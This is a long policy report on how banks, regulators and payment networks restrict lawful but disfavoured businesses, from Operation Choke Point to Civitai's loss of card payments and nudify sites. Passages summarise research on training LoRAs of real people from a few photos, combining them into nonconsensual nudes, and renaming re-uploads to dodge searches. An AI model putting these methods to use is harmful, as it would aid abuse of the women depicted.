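Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published internal Justice Department memos in May 2014. In one, officials acknowledged that banks might stop serving lawful lenders but advised that this should not change the investigation. The FDIC withdrew its list two months later.

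In 2015 the Justice Department's internal ethics office cleared the department's lawyers of misconduct. That September the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played only a small part in the operation and that examiners had not used the list to single out banks. The inspector general also found that banks had nonetheless got that impression, and that officials had discouraged some of them from serving payday lenders. In 2016 the inspector general described heavier pressure on banks to stop lending against customers' expected tax refunds. The Justice Department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over and would not be repeated.

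The evidence that officials put pressure on lawful businesses is fairly good for payday and tax-refund lending and weak for guns and pornography. No review found that officials told banks to drop gun or pornography businesses. But the reviewers mainly examined the agencies' conduct, so it is unclear how many customers banks dropped on their own initiative after reading the list.

### When persuasion becomes a threat

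In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a case about what a regulator had said to financial firms about the National Rifle Association (NRA). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks in the state. Her department had been investigating NRA-endorsed insurance policies that illegally covered intentional crimes. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she issued guidance urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Three insurance firms paid penalties and agreed not to offer NRA-endorsed policies in the state, even lawful ones.

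The NRA sued, and in *NRA v. Vullo* the Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Because the lower court had dismissed it early, the justices assumed that the NRA's account was true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied the rule Judge Posner had used in the Backpage case, that officials may persuade but not threaten. The test is whether a reasonable listener who knew the circumstances would understand the official to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech.

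Lower courts had been using four questions to decide this, and Sotomayor accepted them as guides:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have regulatory power over the listener?
- Did the listener take the message as a threat?
- Did the official mention bad consequences for refusing?

No single factor decides a case, so a judge has to consider the facts together. The appeals court erred by considering them one at a time. On its own, Vullo's guidance looked like routine advice about risk, but it looked like a threat when read with her private offer of leniency to Lloyd's, which she had the power to fine. Sheriff Dart had far less power over Visa than Vullo had over insurers, yet his letters about Backpage had failed a similar test.

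The ruling would have done little for the payday lenders, because making a loan is not speech. A pornography site, or a company that sells AI-generated pictures, has a better claim, but it must show what officials said and why, and those conversations are usually private. The ruling also does not require an insurer or a bank to take a customer back, and a company that wins may not receive damages. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

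### The fair access rule and the order of August 2025

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already tried to create something like a duty to serve. On 14 January 2021, six days before Donald Trump's first term ended, it finalised a fair access rule for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The rule would have required them to assess each customer individually, against numerical and impartial standards set in advance. The OCC shelved it two weeks later, under the new administration, and it never took effect.

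Trump returned to the subject on 7 August 2025 with Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order condemns "politicized or unlawful debanking", which it defines as restricting a customer's services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business that the firm disfavours "for political reasons". That last condition matters to adult sellers because a bank that objects to pornography on grounds of taste, or because it fears disputed payments, can say its reasons are not political.

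The order gives instructions to agencies, not to banks. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing “Politicized or Unlawful” Debanking* (2025) lists the banking regulators, the credit-union regulator and the Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans to small firms. Regulators had to look for past debanking and stop considering reputational risk. They also had to refer cases of unlawful debanking based on religion to the Attorney General, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The referral requirement specifies religion because American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion but does not mention politics or occupation.

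The SBA's instructions came closest to a remedy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the agency told its lenders to find customers they had debanked, including anyone they had refused payment processing, and to offer the service again. Lenders had to report on their compliance by 5 January 2026. However, customers whom lenders overlook cannot sue under the executive order because, like most such orders, it contains a clause saying that it creates no enforceable rights.

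### Nine banks and nine trades

The OCC (2025) reported in its preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks restricted nine kinds of customer between 2020 and 2023, often because of how serving them might look. These included customers in Arctic drilling, coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, cryptocurrency and adult entertainment. One bank had limited activities that "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Others required extra review of anyone who had attracted bad press.

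In its one-sentence entry on adult entertainment, the OCC wrote that parts of "some" banks had either limited services to sellers of adult products or sent their requests to a more senior reviewer. By contrast, it wrote that "most" banks had restricted coal. The OCC counted both practices in the adult entertainment entry as restrictions, although a senior reviewer could still approve a request. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the findings a "nothing burger" in a blog post quoted by Banking Dive. He said the OCC had shown heightened review, not refusals, and that the banks' conduct was "100% legal". He was right about the law for most of these customers, but he slightly overstated the lack of refusals, since some banks had declared that they would not serve companies that earned a certain share of their revenue from coal.

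The OCC's review did not examine the agency's own role in debanking. It did not address any pressure that federal agencies had put on banks under earlier administrations, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025). The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, has since conceded part of the point, saying the agency was looking into whether its own priorities, including its supervision of money-laundering controls, had made banks overcautious, according to American Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*.

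In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to stop their examiners from criticising a bank over reputational risk, or encouraging it to close an account because of the customer's views, protected speech or lawful but "politically disfavored" business. The final rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). It should make another list like the FDIC's much harder to publish. But it restrains examiners, not banks, so a bank that fears bad publicity may still turn away a pornography site. It also does not bind the Justice Department, which ran Operation Choke Point, or state officials like Vullo.

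In the same month as Trump's order, however, state attorneys general urged payment firms to cut off sellers of AI-made fake nudes.

### The letters to the payment companies

On 26 March 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about debanking. He told Visa that a refusal could break consumer law in two ways. It could be deceptive if it went against what customers reasonably expected from the company's terms, or unfair under the same test of unavoidable harm that the ACLU had used against Mastercard in 2023.

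The warnings concern political and religious views, and the phrase "lawful business activities" appears only once, in a quotation from Trump's order. Ferguson also cited the abandoned 2021 fair access rule in a footnote for comparison.

Neither the deception argument nor the unfairness argument helps an adult seller much. Mastercard openly reserves the right to refuse anything it considers damaging to its brand, and Stripe publishes a ban on pornography. A seller who loses service under such terms has been treated as the terms said, so the deception argument favours companies with broad, explicit bans. On unfairness, Ferguson reasoned that customers cannot avoid the harm when the speech that got them rejected had "no logical connection" to their dealings with the payment company. That reasoning fits a baker who loses an account over a political post, but not a site that sells sexual pictures,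 because the pictures are what the payments are for.

Other passages are more useful to such sellers. Ferguson wrote that the payment companies' market power and their rivals' similar behavior suggest that customers cannot escape a refusal, much as the ACLU had argued for performers. He also condemned cutting off "legitimate businesses" because they had angered "overzealous activists", which some itch.io developers would say happened to them. His closing warning covers any refusal that is "otherwise unfair", whatever the reason. A future commission could use these passages to build a case for adult or AI sellers, but the sellers could not bring it themselves, because only the FTC can sue under this part of the law.

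Ferguson added that networks must not "turn a blind eye" when their member banks debank people. Visa is therefore under pressure from both sides, accused in the Fleites lawsuit of keeping Pornhub's owner as a merchant and warned by the FTC about banks that drop customers too readily. Visa's safest response is probably to protect customers with political grievances and keep treating adult sellers as a risk.

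### The report of October 2026

The OCC published its fuller report on 14 October 2026, after going through nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. This time it described individual refusals. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, recounts several:

- PNC declined a credit line to a media company after staff objected to its conservative owners.
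- Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights as well as a gun-rights organisation.
- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics.

These cases are better evidence than the policies published in December because they show what staff did and sometimes why. Brown also reports that the OCC could not determine how common debanking was or how much it harmed customers, and that not every case proved political discrimination. For example, when an anti-immigration group applied for a pandemic loan, TD Bank worried about the group's views, but the group did not qualify anyway.

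Adult entertainment had almost disappeared from the OCC's public presentation. The agency's announcement names six restricted sectors, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). It leaves out three that were named in December: adult entertainment, payday lending and political committees. Gould presented the report in Kentucky beside a Republican congressman, Andy Barr, and people from the local coal and gun industries, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026). He said the agency was considering further changes to its rules for the largest banks.

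In June 2026 Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, sent several financial institutions sweeping subpoenas about whether they had illegally dropped customers for political reasons. *Jeanine Pirro Subpoenas Major Banks Over Debanking Allegations* (McGrady, 2026) lists a customer's profession among the reasons under investigation. In 2013 the Justice Department had subpoenaed banks to ask why they were keeping certain customers.

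### Performers who lost their accounts in 2026

Cherie DeVille, an adult performer with her own company and employees, said in 2026 that Bank of America had closed her accounts because of her work. The bank denied this. It told reporters, and DeVille in a letter she posted online, that it had acted on "recent transactional activity" under federal rules that require banks to monitor accounts. According to Riverfront Times' *Bank of America Closed a Porn Star’s Accounts Because of Her Career*, DeVille called the letter a lie, said she knew hundreds of creators the bank had dropped, and demanded that the bank follow Trump's order. She soon found another bank, but acknowledged that many performers could not.

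Another performer, Alix Lynx, said Chase had closed her accounts without giving a specific reason. *Adult Creators Continue to Experience Debanking*, published by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association, reports that she came to suspect her profession was the cause only after hearing of similar closures. The coalition concluded that the problem had continued despite federal recognition, and it is raising money to open a credit union for the industry.

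Two named cases and one performer's estimate are too little evidence to establish how often this happens, which is hard to determine for two reasons. If Bank of America had reported DeVille's transactions to the government as suspicious, telling her would have been a crime. Her profession and the reason the bank gave could also both have played a part. Performers receive irregular payments from many sources, some of them abroad, and monitoring software may flag that pattern even if nobody at the bank disapproves of pornography.

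Adult sellers also face open refusals from payment companies. In Mashable's *Adult creators are still getting debanked* (2026), Stripe said it does not support adult content, and PayPal said sellers need its approval in advance. A founder of a creator-owned site told Mashable that specialist processors charge up to 15%, compared with Stripe's 2.9%. In January, Bloomberg Law's *OCC Debanking Report May Pave Way to Porn Payments* (2026) raised the possibility that the Comptroller's findings would open ordinary payment services to the industry, but there has been little sign of that since.

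### The banks' defence

Banks answer that choosing customers is part of their job. They have to lend prudently, and federal law requires them to identify their customers and to monitor and report suspicious payments. TD Bank, one of the nine banks in the OCC's review, agreed in October 2024 to pay about $3 billion over weak controls against money laundering. No bank has paid anything comparable for closing an innocent person's account. Seth DuCharme, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), said few if any customers are worth the risk of government scrutiny, so banks will "always" lean towards caution.

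The OCC accepted in October that money-laundering rules can justify refusing service, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". The Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby, told Brown it supported preventing political and religious discrimination and backed the move away from reputational risk in supervision. JPMorgan said it prohibits such discrimination and agreed with the administration that years of scrutiny had made the industry too cautious.

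This defence is strong for an account with unexplained transfers but much weaker for a policy against a whole trade. The documents the OCC quoted in 2025 referred to protests, headlines and the banks' own values, which have nothing to do with money laundering. Payment companies often add that adult sales lead to many chargebacks. Maggie MacDonald, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told Mashable that she had not seen measured data to support this. Even if the claim is true on average, a processor can see each seller's disputes and could judge the seller by those.

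### Bills that would create a duty to serve

Florida has gone further than the federal government. A 2023 state law forbids financial institutions to refuse customers over their politics or religion, or over any factor that is not "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based", including factors related to the customer's line of business. As written, it would protect a lawful pornography studio or AI company. But only state authorities can enforce it, and officials who campaigned for it on behalf of gun sellers and conservatives may be reluctant to use it to help a pornographer. The US Treasury warned in 2024 that such laws could interfere with controls on money laundering. Spencer Fane reports that more states are proposing fair access laws, although the industry wants a single federal rule to override them.

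The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican senator Kevin Cramer, would penalise large banks that refuse people who comply with the law, and would let those people sue for triple damages. It would also bar card networks from blocking lawful sellers, directly or through their banks, because of "political or reputational risk considerations". This would conflict with Mastercard's ban on sales that harm its brand. The bill has apparently not become law.

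The planned fine on a network is at most 10% of the value of the services it refuses, and no more than $10,000 per violation. The imaginary image site from the start of this report takes $60,000 a year. If "value" means the network's usual 0.2% fee, refusing the site for a year would cost the network $12. If it means the site's sales, the cost would be $6,000, still far less than the $200,000 that Mastercard can charge an acquirer over one bad seller. A network could also cite the danger of illegal images, rather than its brand, as its reason for refusing. That reason would be hard to disprove for an image generator, because nobody has seen the pictures it will make next.

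## Civitai and Tensor.Art: payment pressure on AI model sharing

Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, lost the ability to take card payments in 2025 because it was hard to vouch for what an image generator would produce. Civitai now runs one site for customers who pay by card and another for sexual material.

### What Civitai hosts

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million monthly visitors by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Users share downloadable models, most of them adapted from open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Civitai also has its own generator, which runs these models for people without a powerful computer. Customers pay for it in a site currency called Buzz, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. They can also post "bounties", which offer Buzz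 to whoever makes the model or picture they describe.

Many of the uploads are LoRAs, small add-on files. To make one, a user keeps a large image model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones on example pictures. The large model can already draw bodies, clothes and rooms, so a LoRA trained on photographs of one woman has to supply little more than her appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that training such a LoRA takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a top-end gaming card has.

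Users can load several LoRAs at once, which makes NCII easy to produce. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups whose members downloaded one Civitai model of a real person and another of a sex act, combined them on their own or rented computers, and posted the results elsewhere. Civitai had always banned sexual pictures of real people from its own pages, but neither model broke that rule.

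### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, used Civitai's API to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, four-fifths of them LoRAs. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Not all the subjects were famous, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

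The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using each variant's name and description. About 2,080 were meant to imitate an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Such models were especially common among adaptations of Flux, which came out in August 2024, and they made up 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai that December. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found 33,804 marked as imitating a real person.

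These counts show a large supply of likenesses and a large demand for them, but not how many sexual fakes resulted. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, since Civitai would remove openly sexual models of celebrities. The bounty data are consistent with that explanation. Among 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 that asked for a real person's likeness, and 299 of these included no example picture rated R or higher.

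The uploaders earned very little from tips. Hawkins and colleagues put the total for all the celebrity models at about 1.5 million Buzz ($1,500), or one cent per hundred downloads. Civitai also paid creators when other people generated pictures with their models, but most uploaders probably weren't motivated by money. Payment companies could therefore put little direct pressure on the uploaders, but a great deal on the site.

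### Civitai loses its cards

Payment processors gave Civitai an ultimatum in January 2025, but it told its users the details only in October. Civitai (2025) wrote that the processors had demanded it remove all NSFW ("not safe for work") content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not have satisfied them.

In April, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and fetishes involving bodily fluids, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The company also stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find.

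That was not enough, and on 20 May Civitai announced that its card processor would leave on the 23rd. The processor left on the 22nd without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) did not name the processor or any written rule the site had broken, and it mentioned no way to appeal. It said that some payment companies treat generative-AI sites as high-risk, especially sites that allow mature content from users, even when that content is legal.

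Civitai was much larger than the hypothetical image site with 500 subscribers, but still too small to justify the risk to an acquirer. In April, 29,500 people bought Buzz. If each spent $10 a month, sales came to about $3.5 million a year, and an acquirer that kept 1% earned about $35,000. Mastercard's full $200,000 penalty for one bad seller would have exceeded five years of that income.

On the day the processor left, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) gave the example of Indiana Jones fan art, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

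Civitai expected to have card payments back within a month, but they didn't return until October, and then only on a separate site without sexual content. In the meantime it sold Buzz through gift cards, cryptocurrency and ZKP2P, a service for buying cryptocurrency from other people. The number of buyers fell to 13,800 in September, less than half of April's number. Some of the fall was probably temporary, because Civitai had urged users to stock up on Buzz and annual memberships before card payments stopped. Activity fell much less than sales. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a Civitai user, put the number of generated works published in the first days of July 12% below the average for the same days of the previous four months.

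### Processors, laws and reporters

Civitai wrote that banning depictions of real people was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that the change had to be finished that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, the American law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery, which the president had signed three days earlier.

Neither law required the ban. The American law punishes people who publish intimate images and makes sites remove them on request, while the European one mainly requires labels on synthetic media. A picture of Ford in a hat falls outside the American law, and a label would satisfy the European one. The laws may well have made processors more nervous about likenesses, but the ban's scope and deadline came from the payment talks. Civitai did become unavailable in Britain because of a law, the Online Safety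 Act.

Civitai says the processors made different demands. The demand in January was to remove sexual content. Specialist processors, which accept riskier sellers, would not negotiate until the themes banned in April were removed, and then wanted depictions of real people removed too. Civitai had just deleted its users' work and had an interest in blaming someone else, but its account explains why the rules changed twice in five weeks, which the laws do not.

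Press reports had been less effective on their own. In September 2023 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* revealed that Stripe was handling Civitai's payments, although Stripe's published rules banned pornographic "literature, imagery and other media". Civitai went on taking cards for another 20 months. After a further investigation, Civitai began automatically steering sexual prompts away from depicting children, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The models of real people stayed up until Civitai risked losing card payments. But the reporting may have given processors their reason to worry, and Maiberg credits both the reporting and the processors' pressure.

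Some limits had nothing to do with payments. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. As a result, Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing Stability AI's core models from its generator.

### Tensor.Art follows

Many of Civitai's users had moved to Tensor.Art, a rival whose import tool copied their models across. On 11 July 2025, seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced that it too would restrict sexual content and celebrity likenesses, and switched off the import tool. It gave creators 72 hours and asked them to say which of their models were "safe for work", so that it would not hide those by mistake.

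Tensor.Art attributed the decision to "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" but named none of them. It said the import tool had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) noted that Tensor.Art called its restrictions temporary, whereas Civitai had made similar ones permanent and still had no processor.

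A user whose model Civitai deleted in May could lose it again in July after moving it to another site. Moving helps only if the new site does not need the same card networks, and a site that accepts many banned models soon faces the same scrutiny.

### One catalogue, two sites

Civitai regained card payments by creating a separate site for card customers. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of the site without sexual content. In October it turned Green into a separate site with its own currency, green Buzz, which customers could buy by card through Stripe. The main site used yellow Buzz. Both sites accepted blue Buzz, which users earn free by taking part, but from October nobody could spend it on sexual images. Civitai called this change essential for taking cards safely. A payment processor's conditions therefore also restricted people who had never paid Civitai, on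 a site where cards did not work.

Civitai divided its content further in April 2026. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, it made civitai.com the safe-for-work site and moved all mature content to a new address, civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, says that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

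Cryptocurrency is a poor substitute for a card if the customer wants to spend $10. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's weekly announcements, shows that Civitai sets a minimum deposit and that a customer who sends less cannot get the money back. Until September, a fault sometimes kept the page from showing the minimum.

Civitai.com and civitai.red share one catalogue. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site. Software checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the creator types, but both versions share the same files, downloads and reviews. The generator on civitai.com blocks mature images, but a model downloaded from either site works the same way when run at home.

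In September 2026 Civitai slightly loosened its rules on civitai.red. It dropped its April 2025 ban on sexual content involving mind-altered states there, but kept the bans on incest, non-consent, and drugs in sexual scenes. It also stated that the incest ban covers human and humanoid characters. If processors were the only reason for these rules, Civitai would have had little cause to keep them on a site that doesn't take cards. Civitai may believe in the rules, or may hope to bring a card processor back to civitai.red.

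Creators now have better ways to object to removals. Since August 2026 Civitai has told them in its removal notices which rule they broke, and since October they have been able to appeal through a form on the site, even if Civitai has banned their account. Some appeals are free and others require a fee. But Civitai decides the appeals, so creators can use them to get a moderator's mistake corrected but not to contest a rule that a payment processor wanted.

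### Consent forms for people who do not exist

Mastercard wrote its 2021 standard for adult sites with photographs and video in mind, but the phrase "upload or generate content" seems to cover a site that sells sexual pictures made to order.

Such a site can easily check the identity of the customer who types the prompt. But if the picture shows an invented woman, the proof of age and consent that the standard requires cannot exist. An acquirer could conclude that the site can never comply, or that no consent is missing because the woman isn't real. The second reading is more sensible, but it has a serious weakness, because a reviewer cannot tell from the finished picture whether the woman is invented or is a customer's classmate.

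Consent paperwork is most useful for LoRAs, because they add the real person's likeness. A site could ask uploaders whose photographs they used and whether that person agreed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting such a model. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working on verification standards that might let it allow real people's likenesses again, but it has apparently not done so. A small staff could check the uploads, since even at the peak in December 2024, users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models, or about 80 a day.

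Uploaders can evade enforcement by lying. Civitai said in October 2026 that it now checks only the trigger word for LoRAs that users train on Civitai's computers. This is the word that calls up the LoRA's subject in a prompt. The check can catch a film star's name, but it won't recognise a neighbour's, and an uploader can always use a made-up word. Maiberg made the same objection to the ban itself, since automated systems would not recognise people who are not well known.

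Rules about age are harder to enforce than rules about consent because an invented character, unlike a performer, has no date of birth, only an apparent age and whatever age the prompt claims. If a rule relies on the claimed age, users can evade it by typing "25". If it relies on appearance, it will remove some characters meant to be young adults, and reviewers may disagree about which. In October 2026 Civitai changed its terms for civitai.com to prohibit sexual content involving minors "in any style". This covers drawings, but reviewers must still judge whether a drawn character is a minor.

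Review before publication is no easier to apply, because a generator delivers each picture to one customer, who may never show it to anyone. If delivery counts as publication, someone has to look at every picture first. At five seconds each and $20 an hour, that adds nearly 3 cents, or 28 Buzz, to the price of a picture, and a stranger sees everything the customer makes. If only posting in the public gallery counts, review is cheap but misses fakes that a customer makes to blackmail someone.

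Mastercard's rule for live video is a closer match. Software can scan the prompt and the picture before the customer receives it, though it is uncertain how well this would work. Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software over the example pictures in Civitai's bounties and compared the results with Civitai's own ratings. The two agreed on whether a bounty was safe for work in 77% of cases, or 84% if pictures rated R counted as safe, so part of the disagreement was about how to classify R-rated pictures. Judging whether a picture is safe for work is also easier than judging whether it shows a real person's face or a child's body.

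Visa's and Mastercard's bans now extend to AI-generated fakes. Stripe's ban, as it stood in 2023, covered any media "depicting nudity or explicit sexual acts", so it forbade explicit images of a consenting performer, explicit cartoons and a fake nude of a classmate alike. None of these rules explains how the operator of an image generator could show that it will not make the forbidden pictures, and an acquirer that has to guess will find it safest to refuse all sexual content.

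### Where the models went

Users began saving Civitai's models before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and that a group organised on the chat service Discord had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The group gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. It also built a website where visitors could enter a deleted model's old name or address and get a link to the copy.

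About a tenth of the deleted models survived in one place, and others presumably survived elsewhere. But Maiberg quotes a member of the archiving project who said that "many thousands" of models could not be saved because Civitai had blocked access sooner than expected. Maiberg also quotes a prolific maker of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) who complained about the removals.

Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban cannot remove the copies already on people's computers after 15 million downloads. Those copies still work, and anyone with 20 photographs of a person can train a new LoRA of them, even if Civitai never hosted one.

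The best measurement of what happened next is indirect. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked, from November 2024 to September 2025, three forums that host sexual deepfakes. It studied the effects of the passage of the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site that shut in early May 2025 after losing a service provider. It estimated what would have happened without these events from the forums' other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section beforehand. Deepfake posting stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums, and requests for new deepfakes rose.

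Civitai lost card payments and deleted models in the middle of this period, so the study is also some evidence, though not strong, that neither change reduced the total by much. The events came within weeks of each other, and people moving over from MrDeepfakes could have hidden a fall caused by one of them. Forum members are also committed users, who are the most likely to have kept copies of the models. The rise in requests might mean that people who could no longer find a ready-made model were asking someone else to make the picture, or only that more people wanted fakes.

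The ban probably did most to stop casual users. Before May 2025, anyone could type a name into a popular site and download a model of that person. Afterwards they had to know about the archive, or find a suitable graphics card and learn to train a LoRA, and some would give up. But nudify services require only one photograph and no skill, so a casual user who only wanted a nude picture had an easier way to get one.

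### The fakes and the fiction

The ban on models of real people seems the easiest of these rules to defend. Almost all the subjects were women, and Hawkins and colleagues saw no suggestion in their sample that any had agreed. Lawful work was also lost, including fan art and some satire. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among the re-uploads, which people could have used to mock him. Civitai could have exempted politicians, but that would have exposed female politicians to the same abuse as actresses.

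It is harder to say whom the other rules protect, since a drawing of hypnosis or a fictional incest scene depicts no real person. A supporter could argue, as Collective Shout did about games, that such material teaches people to accept abuse, or that models of sex acts can be combined with models of real people to make fakes. The second argument is stronger, but a fake showing only ordinary nudity is enough to humiliate someone, and a rule against unusual fetishes doesn't prevent that.

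If Civitai reported it accurately, the processors' first demand, to remove all sexual content, was also a poor way to target NCII. It would have taken down models of sex acts but left up any LoRA of a real woman whose example pictures showed her clothed. It would also have removed far more than NCII. In Ghosh and colleagues' sample, 43% of bounties had at least one example picture rated R or higher, while fewer than 7% asked for a real person. A payment company that wanted to avoid funding NCII could have started with requests for real people.

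## Nudify services and Grok

A nudify service turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. These services sell almost nothing except nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), whereas Civitai hosted a lot of lawful work alongside its models of real people. Visa and Mastercard ban NCII, so suppliers should find nudify services easier to refuse than any business described so far. Many of these services have stayed open anyway. The largest known burst of sexualised fakes came from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X.

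### What a nudify site runs on

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reviewed 85 websites that sell fake nudes. The sites' source code suggests that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Indicator later found that ten of the leading sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. It also found that Meta had run at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, which brought Indicator's count for the year to more than 25,000.

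No single one of these suppliers is a chokepoint. A site that loses Google's sign-in button can ask customers for an email address, and a site that loses its host can rent from another. The counts also don't prove that Amazon or Cloudflare knew what they were serving, since both sign up customers online and may never have looked at a particular site. Ignorance became a weaker excuse after Indicator published its findings.

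Losing card payments would hurt nudify services more. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, a study by the network analysis company Graphika, describes one service that sells packages of "desires" and another that sells "gems", which customers spend on images. The bank can see that a customer bought credits, but not what they used them for. Another service claims that people who referred customers to it have earned $2.6 million, though Graphika could not verify this.

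App stores have a better view of what apps do because they review them before listing them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. UltraViolet (2026), a women's rights group, and 53 other organisations cited this research in a letter to the state attorneys general. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Apple then removed 27 of them and Google 31, but Google later reinstated many. In April the project found that both stores were running paid advertisements for nudify apps in some search results, and that 31 such apps had ratings that allowed minors to use them.

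UltraViolet thinks the stores tolerate these apps for the money. But at the usual commission of 15% to 30%, $117 million in sales would have brought Apple and Google a total of $18 million to $35 million, which is trivial for them. The apps also earned only 17 cents per download, so many are probably general photo editors or image generators that most people use for something else. A reviewer who tests such an app on a landscape will not discover that it can undress people. The stores can reasonably cite this mixed use when they miss an app, but it is a poor excuse for selling ads on the search term "nudify".

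### How MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes, the biggest site for deepfake pornography, disappeared in early May 2025. Its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had "terminated service permanently" and that they had lost too much data to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). At its peak in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to academic research that *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites for comparison with Grok.

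404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider had left or why, so the closure may not be proof for campaigners that one supplier can do what years of complaints had not. The provider might have objected to the videos, received a request from the police or gone unpaid. The site also lost data, and a site can easily change hosts only if it has backups. If the provider held the only copy of the videos, the site depended on an otherwise replaceable supplier because its operators had been careless about backups. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that the closure did not reduce the posting of deepfakes on three other forums.

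### The attorneys general write to the payment firms

On 22 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories sent a letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, and a similar one to the companies that run the main search engines. In the payment letter they asked each firm to describe how it identifies sellers of deepfake NCII and withdraws payment authorisation from them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They wanted the firms to actively search for these sellers, not just respond to complaints. They noted that some sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their webpages.

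The letter was milder than the ones Sheriff Dart sent about Backpage. The attorneys general cited no law that the payment firms might have broken, set no deadline, and began by saying they respected the firms' First Amendment rights. They can sue companies, and they twice warned the firms against "complicity" or being "complicit", which a cautious lawyer might read as hinting at a lawsuit. Under the test from *NRA v. Vullo*, though, the letter looks like persuasion rather than a threat. Much of what it targeted was illegal to publish, so it had less effect on lawful speech than Dart's demand that firms stop processing payments for all Backpage ads.

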